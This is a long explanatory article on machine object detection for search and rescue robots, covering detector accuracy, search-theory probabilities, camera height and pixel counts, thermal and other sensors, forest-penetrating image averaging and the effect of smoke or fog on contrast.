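# Reliable object identification by machines for search and rescue robotics

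## What rescue robots must recognise and what a mistake costs

Search and rescue robotics uses uncrewed machines, mostly small drones and tracked or wheeled ground vehicles, to look for lost, trapped or injured people. Nearly all of these machines carry cameras, and one drone can take more pictures in a day than a rescue team has time to look at. Some teams therefore use software for object identification, which in this field means marking likely people and objects in the pictures so that a human can look at the marked ones first. How far a team can rely on the software depends on how often it misses a person, how often it mistakenly marks a rock or a branch, and whether those rates hold in terrain and weather that its developers never photographed.

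### What the camera has to pick out

A hiker standing upright in a meadow in a red jacket is easy to recognise. In *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Manzini (2023) describe harder cases from their work with search teams: a person under a tree, trapped, bent into an odd pose by broken bones, or covered in mud and leaves. After the 2015 Blanco River floods in Texas, searchers presumed that the water had carried the missing people one to three miles downstream and left them muddy and tangled in wreckage.

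In a collapsed building, a robot may see only a hand or a shoe between slabs, covered in the same grey dust as everything else. After an explosion or a train crash, dozens of people may be sitting, walking or lying close together, some of them dead, and medics need the position of every one, including those who neither move nor call out. Finding the dead also matters to families and the authorities, but a body soon cools, and a thermal camera, which records temperature differences instead of visible light, can then detect little.

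Rescue robots must also recognise clues such as a dropped backpack, helmet or jacket, which can show a search manager which valley the person went down. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) found that the image collections used to build person-finding software often leave such objects out. Some deliberately include them as examples of what not to detect, which trains the software to ignore objects a searcher would want to know about.

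### What drones and ground robots each contribute

In Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*, Bill Sample, who runs the drone programme of a volunteer rescue team in Chaffee County, Colorado, describes using drones for dangerous jobs such as scouting a cliff, dirty ones such as crossing a swamp, and tedious ones such as combing a bare mountainside. He says a drone covers almost a square mile an hour in good visibility. A drone can follow the Arkansas River at 25 or 30 miles per hour, while a raft drifts at about 8 and its crew must dodge boulders as they search. On Broad Peak in the Himalaya, mountaineers used a drone to locate a Scottish climber who had been alone for 36 hours without supplies and whose own team thought he was dead.

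People watched the video in that case, as they usually do for live flights of this kind. Murphy and Manzini describe how the work changes as a search goes on. In the first hour, a drone may make a quick map. Then a pilot flies a hasty search along roads, power lines, open fields and shorelines while watching the screen. If that fails, the drone flies parallel lines over a whole sector and photographs all of it, producing between 1,000 and 50,000 images. Team members inspect these one by one on a large monitor, a job they call squinting. Software can help most with this slow and tiring work.

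Ground robots cover little area, but they are useful in places that a drone cannot enter or see into, such as the gap under a fallen floor, a tunnel or a building full of gas. They can also stay beside a casualty with a lamp and a microphone. A ground robot's camera looks along the floor from a few centimetres up, often in the dark, at part of a body close by, whereas a survey drone looks straight down on a whole person from far above. Software built for one view cannot be assumed to work with the other. Murphy and Manzini warn that even tilting a drone's camera away from the vertical may be enough to spoil the results of a program trained on vertical pictures.

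### From an image to scored boxes

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. A detector is a program that marks where it finds a person or object in an image, usually with a rectangle called a box, and gives each mark a score.

Current detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. They learn what a person looks like from example images rather than a written description, so they cannot learn anything those images lack. To train a network, people first draw boxes around every person in thousands of images. The network processes an image, and a training program measures how far the output is from the hand-drawn boxes and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the early steps of the chain respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later steps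 respond to combinations of these that appeared with people in the training images.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes how such a network, once trained, handles a new scene. The network scores many overlapping candidate regions by how likely each is to contain an object. A person will lie inside several of these regions, so a second step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring region in each overlapping group and discards the others. The result is a short list of boxes with scores, typically between 0 and 1.

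People are small in drone images. In the collection that Manzini and Murphy used to train their detector, the average box around a person measured 64 pixels a side. Their network accepted images of 512 by 512 pixels, and shrinking a photograph 4,000 pixels wide to fit would have left a 64-pixel person about 8 pixels wide. So they cut each photograph into 512-pixel tiles, ran the detector on every tile and merged the boxes that overlapped.

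The operator then sets a confidence threshold, the score above which a detector's mark is reported. Everything below it disappears from view.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a team has 1,000 drone images, 20 of which show one person each. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector reports 40 boxes, 16 of them on people.

Recall is the share of the people or objects in the images that the detector reports, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, here 16 of 40, or 0.40. The other 24 reports are false alarms, made where there is no person or object of interest. Over 1,000 images, that is 0.024 false alarms per image.

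| Invented example, 20 people in 1,000 images | Reports | Correct | Recall | Precision | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| Threshold 0.5, unfamiliar terrain | 100 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.094 |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes most of the false alarms, but the detector also misses four people it had found at the lower threshold. The last row shows domain shift, a difference between the images a detector was trained on and those it processes in use. The program and threshold are the same as in the top row, and only the landscape is different.

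In every row, an image with a missed person looks exactly like an image of empty ground, since neither has a box on it. Such a miss is a silent failure, meaning that it leaves no trace in the output, whereas the first person to look at a false alarm can see the mistake.

Manzini and Murphy's detector reached a recall of 0.914 and a precision of 0.828 on the standard test images for their collection, at a threshold of 0.5. Under a stricter convention for deciding when a box matches a person, the same detector got 0.840 and 0.786 on the same images, so a buyer should ask which convention was used. They then ran it on 18,759 frames from the 2023 search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker missing in the mountains of southern Nara, Japan. It marked something in 1,377 of them. The reviewers thought four were worth passing to the search teams, and none led to her. The detector often marked bushes, rocks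 and branches as people, and it routinely missed plainly visible members of the search party. These misses are the most telling part of the result because the searchers were the only people whose presence in the pictures anyone could confirm, though the paper gives no recall figure for them.

Precision also falls, regardless of the detector's quality, because many images in test collections show a person, whereas a real search may capture the person in only five frames or in none. If five of those 18,759 frames had shown her and the detector had marked all five, she would still have appeared in less than 0.4 per cent of the marked frames. A team that expects the precision of the test set will mistake this expected drop for a software fault.

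### Search theory and the empty search

A detector works on images, while a search manager has to decide which piece of ground to search next. The tool for that is search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed from naval work in the Second World War. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) sets out its three basic quantities. The probability of area is the chance that the person is inside a given piece of ground (the Coast Guard calls it probability of containment). The probability of detection is the chance that a search of an area finds the person, given that the person is there. Their product is the probability of success:

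probability of success = probability of area × probability of detection

If an area has a 0.50 probability of containing the missing person, but searchers would have only a 0.20 probability of detecting them there, multiplying the two gives a 0.10 chance of success. An area of open ground with a 0.20 probability of containing the person and a 0.70 probability of detection gives a 0.14 chance, so it is the better place to send the team.

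Most searches of an area find nothing, but an empty search is still evidence that the person is elsewhere. The strength of that evidence depends entirely on the probability of detection. If the probability that the person is in the area is 0.40, then in 1,000 such searches the person is there 400 times and elsewhere 600 times. With a probability of detection of 0.80, the team finds the person in 320 of those 400 searches and misses them in 80. The team therefore finds nothing in 680 searches, and the person is in the area in 80 of them, so an empty search lowers the probability that the person is there from 0.40 to about 0.12 (80/680).

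Now let the true probability of detection be 0.05. The team finds 20 of the 400 and misses 380. Of 980 empty searches, 380 passed the person by, which is about 0.39. The search has moved the figure by a single percentage point. Written as a formula, with *p* for the probability of area before the search and *d* for the probability of detection, Bayes's rule gives

*p* after an empty search = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

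A team that assumes a detection probability of 0.80 when the true value is 0.05 will mark the searched area on its map as 0.12 instead of 0.39. To see how this affects the team's next move, suppose the remaining prior probability of 0.60 is split equally among three other areas, with 0.20 in each.

| Probability of detection | Searched area after an empty search | Each of the three other areas |
|---|---|---|
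| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

If the probability of detection is 0.80, the searched area drops from the most likely place to the least likely, and the team moves on. At 0.05, it remains almost twice as likely as any other. The ranking reverses at 0.50, so the team only needs to know whether its probability of detection is above or below that value. Another pass at 0.05 with the same drone and detector would achieve little, so the area needs a different method, such as a ground team, dogs, or a flight below the treetops.

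Some manuals skip the division and write down only *p*(1 − *d*), here 0.08 or 0.38. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, see merit in keeping these raw values. In their example, searchers cover an area with a 90 per cent chance of containing the person, with a probability of detection of 0.90, and find nothing. The raw values are then 0.09 for the searched ground and 0.10 for the rest. Division turns these into 47 and 53 per cent, which look like ordinary, nearly even odds between two places. But the raw values add up to only 0.19, a sign that something improbable has happened and that the plan may rest on a false assumption. The person might never have been on the mountain, or the probability of detection might have been wrong. A team that uses a detector should therefore keep both sets of numbers.

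The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, shows how long a missed detection can mislead searchers. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how two ships spent 31 days listening along the planned route for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches then went elsewhere, to the south in August 2009 and mainly to the north and west in spring 2010. A new Bayesian calculation indicated the area near the last known position, and in April 2011 a search there found the wreck within a week, in water the ships had already covered. The beacons had probably failed, in which case the probability of detection on those passes was close to zero.

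### Why recall is not the probability of detection

A supplier's quoted recall of 0.90 is the wrong number to put into the formula above, because recall counts only people who appear in the images. For a search to find someone, the drone must also photograph the spot, and the person must be visible from the air. A reviewer must then recognise a person in the box the detector reports because, under the Coast Guard manual, a detection counts only when someone has identified the object as the one they are looking for.

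If a flight covers 90 per cent of the sector, half of that ground is visible between the trees, the detector's recall is 0.90, and the reviewer accepts nine in ten of its correct boxes, the probability of detection is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.36. If the canopy is dense enough that only 7 per cent of the ground is visible, the probability falls to about 0.05. Even a detector with excellent recall can therefore produce the figure in the worked example over dense forest. In the Wu-Murad search, the Japanese authorities did not use drones in their first effort because of the canopy, and the private teams who flew later seem to have photographed only a small part of the area.

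A drone may pass over a person slowly enough to catch them in several frames, but that does not by itself make a detection nearly certain. If the detector reports a person in a single frame with probability *r*, and if the frames were independent, the chance of at least one report in *n* frames would be 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *r* = 0.5 and ten frames, that gives 0.999. The Coast Guard manual uses the same rule to combine repeated searches of an area, and it states that the rule is for independent events.

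Successive frames are far from independent, because whatever hid the person in one frame, such as a branch or a coat the colour of the rock, is still there a fraction of a second later. If half of all missing people lay in the open, where recall (*r*) is 0.80, and half lay under brush, where it is 0.05, average recall would be 0.425.

| Frames | Chance of a find if frames were independent | Chance with two kinds of hiding place |
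|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.70 |

The extra frames help find the people who were already easy to detect. Even the right-hand column overstates the detector's performance, because it treats frames as independent within each group. If each person were either always or never detectable, ten frames would find no more people than one. Whenever people differ in how detectable they are, putting average recall into the formula gives too high an answer.

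Motro and Ghosh found the same effect with cars. In a recorded drive, a laser-based detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three time steps and then picked it up again. The misses probably occurred because the car was distant and black and absorbed the laser light. If the detector misses a car 5 per cent of the time, independently at each step, three misses in a row reduce the probability that the car still exists from 0.999 to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh instead gave each car a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to persist from one step to the next. Under that model the probability stayed at 0.875. The empty-search calculation goes wrong in the same way, though not on a scale of seconds, when someone treats repeated misses as independent evidence. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) reports that in pedestrian video the chance of detection changed with how much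 of the person was visible. The best-fitting settings also differed between videos, so no single detection rate suits them all.

Search planners measure detection on the ground by sweep width. Cooper and colleagues explain it by comparing two groups of searchers. One finds every object within 50 feet on either side of its path and nothing beyond, while the other finds half the objects within 100 feet on either side. Both find the same number per mile, so both have a sweep width of 100 feet. Coverage, *C*, is the sweep width times the length of the track, divided by the size of the area. For a search without a perfectly regular pattern, the probability of detection is roughly 1 − e<sup>−*C*</sup>. A drone that flies 10 kilometres over 0.3 square kilometres with a sweep width of 30 metres reaches a coverage of 1 and a probability of detection of 0.63. If brush cuts the sweep width to 3 metres,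 the probability for the same flight falls to 0.10.

Sweep width has to come from trials in which searchers look for objects hidden in the relevant terrain. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* describes the first practical method for running such trials on land, with volunteers and at low cost. The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* has separate worksheets for an adult, a child and a clue, because a single pass has a different chance of finding each. A drone team can use the procedure unchanged by treating the drone, the detector and the reviewer together as the searcher.

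### What delay costs

Survival times differ widely between kinds of emergency, and avalanches leave the least time. Rauch, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020*, analysed 1,643 people whose head and chest were under the snow. The estimated chance of survival was 91 per cent after 10 minutes of burial, 76 per cent after 15 and 31 per cent after 30. The margins are wide (11 to 51 per cent for the last figure), partly because many records lacked a burial time and the researchers had to estimate it, but survival clearly falls steeply. Companions dug people out after a median of 10 minutes, and organised rescue teams after 90. A robot that arrives with the organised team comes after the steepest fall, so failing to recognise a victim and losing another half hour reduces the victim's chances less than the journey did.

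People lost on land can usually survive for hours or days. Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU, 2007) reported on searches in Oregon between 1997 and 2003. Survival was high among people found within 17 hours of the first report, moderate between 17 and 51 hours, and low after that. Of those found alive, 99 per cent were found within 51 hours, partly because most searches end quickly. This does not mean that a person still missing at hour 52 has a 1 per cent chance of survival. Annette Adams, one of the researchers, said the result was no reason to call off every search at that point. The study had no data on the missing people's health or outdoor experience. In *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models*, Sava, Twardy and colleagues (2015) show the same decline in survival over time for hikers and for children aged four to six, which they attribute to injury, exposure, exhaustion and dehydration.

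People with dementia often go missing where help is nearby. In the Swedish police records used in *Missing incidents and the risk of harm in persons living with dementia*, 94 per cent of about 1,040 missing people came back unharmed, and the median police search lasted under an hour and a half. Longer searches were associated with more harm, but this may be partly because a person who has fallen and cannot answer takes longer to find.

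A silent failure delays rescue until someone searches the place again. Suppose a drone flies over an injured hiker ten hours after the first report and misses them. Nothing in the output prompts the team to return early, so they cross the sector off and come back a day later. By then, according to these figures, the hiker has moved from Oregon's high-survival group to the moderate one.

### The unequal price of a miss and a false alarm

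The time lost to a false alarm depends on who has to dismiss it. A reviewer at a screen may need ten seconds per frame. At that rate, reviewing the 1,377 marked frames from Japan would take just under four hours, compared with 52 hours for all 18,759. The detector mostly marked rocks and branches, but it still cut the number of frames to review to a fourteenth. That saving is useful only if the detector did not discard the frames that showed the person. A false alarm that sends a ground party up a cliff is more serious because it takes hours of a scarce team's time, keeps the team from searching a better place and puts rescuers at risk.

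If *F* is the loss from checking a box and *M* is the loss from overlooking a real person, a box is worth checking whenever the chance that it shows the person exceeds *F*/*M*. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 looks at a screen, a box with a 1 in 500 chance of being right is worth a look. Sending a ground party has a far larger *F*, so the same box would not justify it. It is therefore better for the detector to report even unlikely boxes to a human reviewer, and for the reviewer to be strict about which ones to pass on to the field.

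The reviewer limits how well this works. Murphy and Manzini observe that squinters, who search images by eye, tire, overlook things and tend not to examine the whole image. After several hundred boxes on tree stumps, a reviewer may click past the one on a person. The detector's log will include a correct report of the person, but the sector will still be marked on the map as searched and empty.

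## Choosing the sensor and the viewing distance

A team determines much of its probability of detection before take-off, when it chooses a camera and a flying height. Flying higher fits more ground into each photograph but leaves fewer pixels for each person, and below a certain number of pixels no detector can tell a person from a log. The type of sensor matters as much, because only some types work in darkness or smoke.

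### How many pixels land on a person

A camera sensor is a grid of pixels whose centres lie a fixed distance apart, the pixel pitch. Lines drawn from the two edges of one pixel cross in the lens and spread out towards the ground, which makes two triangles of the same shape. The triangle inside the camera is one pixel pitch wide and one focal length tall, the focal length being the distance from lens to sensor when the camera focuses on something far away. The triangle outside is as tall as the drone's height above the ground. Its base is the ground sampling distance, the width of ground covered by one pixel. Triangles of the same shape have the same ratio of base to height, so

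ground sampling distance = height × pixel pitch / focal length

For a camera with a pixel pitch of 4 micrometres and a focal length of 10 millimetres, 100 metres above the ground, the formula gives 100 × 0.000004 / 0.010 = 0.04 metres, or 4 centimetres, per pixel. A person lying on the ground, 1.7 metres long and 0.5 metres wide, covers about 42 by 12 pixels. A helmet covers about 6 by 6 pixels, and a hand sticking out of the mud is 2 or 3 pixels across.

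The next table covers the same camera at other heights. The calculations assume photographs of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and a 20-minute flight at 10 metres per second, and ignore turns. Neighbouring photographs overlap by 60 per cent, which Murphy and Manzini consider enough for every point on the ground to appear in at least two photographs.

| Height | Ground sampling distance | Lying person, in pixels | Ground in one photograph | Area per flight |
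|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2 cm | 85 × 25 | 80 × 60 m | 38 hectares |
| 100 m | 4 cm | 42 × 12 | 160 × 120 m | 77 hectares |
| 200 m | 8 cm | 21 × 6 | 320 × 240 m | 154 hectares |

Halving the height doubles the number of flights and quadruples the number of photographs needed to cover the same ground. Flying too low can also make detection worse, because a detector works best on people of the size it learned from. Murphy and Manzini therefore advise setting the height to match the training images. In the collection they used, the average box was 64 pixels, with a standard deviation of 23, so a person 42 pixels long is already near the small end. For that person to appear 64 pixels long, the example drone would have to descend to about 66 metres and would cover a third less area per flight.

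The formula assumes a camera that points straight down at level ground. A drone that flies level at 100 metres above a valley floor may pass only 40 metres above a hillside, where a person lying down is 106 pixels long in the image. Murphy and Manzini recommend "stair stepping", in which the pilot divides the terrain into patches of roughly level ground and flies over each at the same height above its surface. They add that this does not work on cliffs and steep drops.

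### Shrinking the photograph or cutting it into tiles

Shrinking a 4,000-pixel photograph to a detector's 512-pixel input would leave the 42-by-12-pixel person about 5 pixels long and 1.5 wide. *A ROS2 Based Human-in-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that predicts boxes on grids, the finest of which has cells 8 pixels wide. The whole person would fit into one such cell, along with a lot of the surrounding grass. Enlarging the shrunken picture would not restore the lost detail.

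Cutting the photograph into tiles keeps the detail but requires more computation. The tiles must overlap by more than the length of a person, so that anyone on a boundary appears whole in at least one tile. With 512-pixel tiles and an overlap of at least 50 pixels, the photograph needs nine columns and seven rows, so the detector runs 63 times instead of once.

A small computer on a drone may not process photographs as fast as the drone takes them. The onboard computer in *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) took 84 milliseconds to run its detector on a 512-pixel image. At that speed, a photograph split into 63 tiles takes 5.3 seconds to process. The example drone takes a new photograph every 4.8 seconds at 100 metres and every 2.4 seconds at 50 metres, so a backlog would build up at either height, and faster at 50 metres.

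Sending the photographs to a faster computer moves the delay to the radio link. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End UAV–Cloud–AI Pipeline*, timed this for 231 thermal images from night flights over about two hectares of mountainous ground near a city. On average, 12.4 seconds passed between taking an image and having a result. Uploading and converting the file took 10.5 seconds and detection took 1.4, so a faster graphics card would save little time for a team with the same bottleneck.

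### What a thermal camera records

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal camera measures the long-wave part of this radiation, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, and turns it into a brightness for each pixel. The camera needs no lamp, and the colour of a person's jacket does not affect the image.

A thermal camera records the temperature of the outermost surface in its line of sight, so a person stands out only if that surface is warmer or colder than its surroundings. Bare skin at 32 °C is obvious against a meadow at 5 °C. It disappears against rock that the sun has heated to 32 °C, and on hotter sand it appears as a cool patch, which a detector trained on bright bodies may miss. This is why thermal cameras work best in the morning and evening, as Murphy and Manzini find.

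Insulating clothes keep heat in, so their outer surface stays close to air temperature. A warmly dressed hiker may show only a warm face and hands to a thermal camera. Wet clothes lose heat by evaporation and can become colder than the air. In severe cold the body also reduces blood flow to the skin, so the person who most urgently needs help may give the weakest signal. A foil rescue blanket hides its wearer almost completely, because shiny metal gives off little infrared and mostly reflects the cold sky.

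Window glass lets visible light through but blocks long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera pointed at a closed car records the temperature of the window and reflections in it, but not the driver. Water blocks the same wavelengths within a fraction of a millimetre, so a thermal image shows only the head of a swimmer and does not show a body just below the surface.

Thermal cameras on drones also tend to have few pixels. The one that Schedl and his colleagues flew covered about 30 metres of ground with 512 pixels from a height of 35 metres, or 6 centimetres per pixel. From 100 metres, each pixel would cover about 17 centimetres, and a lying person would span roughly 10 by 3 pixels. Each pixel averages everything within it, so a warm face in a pixel that is mostly cold gravel raises the reading only slightly.

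Smoke and fog look alike to the eye but affect thermal cameras very differently. Most smoke particles are well under a micrometre across, which is large enough to scatter visible light, but infrared waves are ten times longer and mostly pass through. Firefighters can therefore use thermal cameras in rooms too smoky to see in. Heat can still obscure the image, because flames and hot gas produce glare and a person has no contrast against walls at skin temperature. Fog droplets are often around 10 micrometres across, close to the wavelength the camera uses, so they scatter and absorb it strongly. A thermal camera may still reach further than a colour camera in thin mist, but it gains little in dense fog or in steam from fire hoses.

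### Averaging away the treetops

Leaves block the view of both colour and thermal cameras, so a single image of a forest shows the ground only through gaps. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that detection in colour images rarely finds a person who is still or partly hidden. Thermal images alone do not solve the problem, because sunlit branches can look as warm as a body.

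Airborne optical sectioning gets round the leaves by combining many views. The 2021 drone of Schedl and colleagues worked as follows:

1. The drone flew a straight line of 30 metres, about 35 metres above the ground, and took one thermal image per metre.
2. For each image, it logged the camera's pose, meaning its position and the direction it pointed.
3. The onboard computer used the poses and a terrain map to project every pixel down to the point on the ground where its line of sight ended.
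4. It averaged all the pixel values that landed on the same point.
5. A detector searched the averaged image for people, and the drone sent any detections to the rescue team.

The averaging works because a branch shifts against the ground as the camera moves. If the drone flies *b* metres at height *H*, a branch at height *h* shifts by *b* × *h* / (*H* − *h*). A branch 10 metres up shifts by 12 metres over the whole flight line and smears into a faint blur, while a person on the ground stays in place. Bracken half a metre up shifts by only 43 centimetres, so the method works much less well against plants just above the body.

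Suppose 20 per cent of the lines of sight reach the ground and the person is 10 °C warmer than the soil. The person then appears 2 °C warmer than the surroundings in the averaged image. If the leaves vary by 3 °C and the views are independent, averaging 30 views reduces that variation to about 0.5 °C, and the person stands out. If 7 per cent of the lines get through, the difference falls to 0.7 °C, barely above the remaining leaf variation.

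Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, tested image averaging with volunteers who lay still or nearly still on the forest floor. Averaging raised recall from 0.50 to 0.93 and precision from 0.25 to 0.96. Using averaged images, the system found 53 of 57 people and raised two false alarms, one of them a dog. Each 30-by-30-metre patch took about ten minutes to scan, and the 2021 design cut this to a tenth by scanning along a single straight line.

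In 17 flights, the 2021 drone found 38 of 42 hidden people. On fixed routes it found 30 of 34, with one false alarm. On the other flights, any detection with a score of at least 0.05 triggered a second pass at right angles to the first, and the drone found all eight people without a false alarm. In one case the second pass raised a real person's score from 0.27 to 0.51 and cut a false detection's score from 0.11 to almost zero. With a fixed threshold of 0.10 and no second pass, the drone would have missed two people and raised two false alarms on those flights.

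These figures are closer to a probability of detection than most published recall figures, because they count everyone under the trees, whether or not a given image showed them. But the sample was only 42 people, and chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 96 per cent. Some of the test sites were also already familiar to the detector. According to coordinates in the two papers, all eight successful second-pass flights were within about ten metres of places where the group had recorded training images a year earlier. On four fixed-route flights more than 600 metres from any training site, the drone found 15 of 18 people.

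The method is also slow. At 1 metre per second, a drone scanning a 30-metre-wide strip covers at most 3.6 hectares on a 20-minute battery, and a square kilometre would take more than nine hours of flight. The camera limited the speed because it took only one image per second, and early trials with faster hardware suggested that 4 to 10 metres per second is possible. The group flew only between October and April to ensure a temperature difference. A person who walks during the pass also blurs, just as branches do.

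Bimber's later work uses several drones to view a moving person from different positions at the same moment. *Seeing through forest with drone swarms* describes the first results, from simulation. Amala Arokia Nathan, Strand and colleagues (2025) then flew six real drones and reached an average precision of 93.2 per cent and an average recall of 95.9 per cent, as reported in *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation*. Their software looks for anything unusual in the averaged image instead of a human shape, so it needs no training pictures of people. However, it can also flag a deer or a sun-warmed stone, so someone still has to check what it finds.

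### Depth, radar and sound

A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in view. That helps in rubble, where a dust-covered arm has the colour of concrete but keeps the shape of an arm. One common design compares the images from two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one:

distance = focal length in pixels × camera spacing / shift in pixels

With a focal length of 640 pixels and cameras 5 centimetres apart, an object 2 metres away shifts by 16 pixels between the two images, and one 10 metres away shifts by 3.2. At 35 metres the shift is less than a pixel. Such a stereo camera suits a ground robot or a drone indoors, but is of little use on a survey flight. Lidar, which times laser pulses, has a longer range. Both sensors can work in the dark if they supply their own light, but smoke and fog scatter that light back and create false surfaces.

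Radio waves pass through smoke, fog and many dry building materials, and radar can detect the movement of a breathing chest behind them. If the chest moves 5 millimetres towards the antenna, the echo's path shortens by 10 millimetres, which is a tenth of a 10-centimetre wavelength and enough for a receiver to measure. But the beam from an antenna 30 centimetres wide spreads to nearly 2 metres at a distance of 5 metres, so radar can suggest that someone is breathing but can't show their outline. Metal blocks the signal, wet concrete weakens it, and the movement of a nearby rescuer can mask it. For wilderness searches, Murphy and Manzini judge that lidar and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes along a flight path, remain unproven.

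Microphones need no line of sight, but an unconscious person may make no sound. If two microphones are 20 centimetres apart, a sound from the side reaches one about 0.6 milliseconds before the other, and the robot can work out the sound's direction from this delay. In rubble, sound travels around slabs, so the direction may lead to an opening instead of the person. A ground robot can stop its motors to listen, which a flying drone cannot do.

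### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion means using several sensors for one decision. Software can merge the measurements before detection, as airborne optical sectioning does with its images, merge features inside the detection network, or run separate detectors and compare their results.

The simplest way to combine separate detectors is to report anything that either one marks. Suppose a colour detector and a thermal detector each have a recall of 90 per cent in the open and 10 per cent under trees, with half the people in each place. Each detector alone finds 50 per cent of the people. Together they find 99 per cent of those in the open and 19 per cent of those under trees, or 59 per cent overall. This is below the 75 per cent they would reach if their misses were unrelated across the two places, because the same leaves block both cameras. The pair also reports the false alarms of both detectors.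 Requiring both to agree removes many false alarms, but it discards everyone whom only one of them can find.

The thermal and colour images must also line up. At 10 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second between the two cameras shifts one image by a metre, or 25 pixels at 4 centimetres per pixel. The warm spot then appears beside the person in the colour image.

Pandey and colleagues tested the combination of colour and depth in fog, using ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots. Their system reads an operator's pointing gestures to steer a drone and does not search for casualties. All the flights were simulated, and all the fog was artificial. They report an average improvement of 46.7 per cent in fog, which is a mean rise of 0.47 in confidence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, across nine combinations of scene and distance. The score fell in two of the nine and stayed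 the same in one.

A new sensor can raise the average score without raising recall. Suppose five people score 0.55 and five score 0.10, with the threshold at 0.5. If the sensor lifts the first five to 0.95 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by 0.20 and recall stays at 0.5. The scores of rocks may rise as well. In five of the nine simulated cases, the colour image scored zero and the depth image scored above zero, so depth probably did recover some detections, but we cannot tell how many from nine simulated cases.

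The results were less encouraging in the paper's larger simulated test. In dense artificial fog, the system read 28 per cent of gestures correctly from colour, 36 per cent from depth and 41 per cent from both. At 7 to 10 metres it lost the person in the depth image too. Another test used videos of real people with fog added by computer. At a visibility of 10 metres, the scores were 77 per cent from depth and 24 per cent from colour, but the software had estimated depth from the fog-free frames, which a drone in real fog would not have.

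### Which sensor for which condition

The table below assumes that the person is within the sensor's range. Only the entry for averaged thermal images under trees is based on the field tests described above. The others follow from how the sensors work, so a team should confirm them with its own equipment. Where the entry is "no" in every column, the probability of detection is effectively zero, and the team will need to search the area with dogs or divers, or by hand.

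| Condition | Colour camera | Thermal camera | Depth sensor | Radar | Microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, cool ground by day | Good | Good | Short range | Short range | If the person calls |
| Open, cool ground at night | Needs a lamp | Good | Short range | Short range | If the person calls |
| Ground at skin temperature | Good by day | Poor | Short range | Short range | If the person calls |
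| Dense canopy | Poor | Poor singly, good when averaged | Poor | Unproven | If the person calls |
| Smoke | Poor | Good away from heat | Poor | Good | If the person calls |
| Dense fog | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | If the person calls |
| Behind closed glass | Good unless it reflects | No | Unreliable | Possible | Muffled |
| Under rubble, breathing | No | No | No | Possible, not through metal | If the person calls or taps |
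| Under rubble, silent and not breathing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Under murky water | No | No | No | No | No |

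## How darkness, smoke, dust and rain hide people from a detector

Floods, storms, wildfires and nightfall prompt many searches, and they also degrade the images a detector relies on. Detectors are trained mostly on photographs taken in calm, clear daylight. Each kind of bad visibility affects an image differently, so a detector that works in rain may fail to find people at dusk.

### How haze removes contrast

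Smoke, dust and fog put small particles between the camera and the ground. The particles block part of the light coming from a person, and they also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens. For each pixel,

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*)

where *J* is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air and *I* is the brightness the camera records. *A* is the airlight, the brightness of the haze itself. The transmission, *t*, is the share of the light from the ground that reaches the camera.

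Suppose a jacket with a brightness of 0.60 lies on grass with a brightness of 0.40, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and is seen through smoke with a brightness of 0.70. At a transmission *t* of 0.25, the jacket appears at 0.675 and the grass at 0.625, so the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. The airlight adds the same amount to both and cancels out, so haze multiplies every difference in brightness by *t*.

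Transmission depends on the optical depth, τ, which is the density of the haze multiplied by the length of the path through it:

*t* = e<sup>−τ</sup>

An optical depth of 1.39 leaves a quarter of the contrast. Doubling the path doubles the optical depth to 2.78 and leaves 6 per cent of the contrast. If a drone at 100 metres looks down through evenly spread smoke with an optical depth of 1.39, descending to 50 metres raises the transmission from 0.25 to 0.50. Descending does not help if the smoke lies in a shallow layer on the ground, because the camera must look through the whole layer from either height. Tilting the camera 45 degrees from the vertical makes the path 1.4 times as long and lowers the transmission from 0.25 to 0.14.

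Software can amplify the remaining contrast, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor. In patchy smoke, it must also estimate how much light the smoke lets through in each part of the image.

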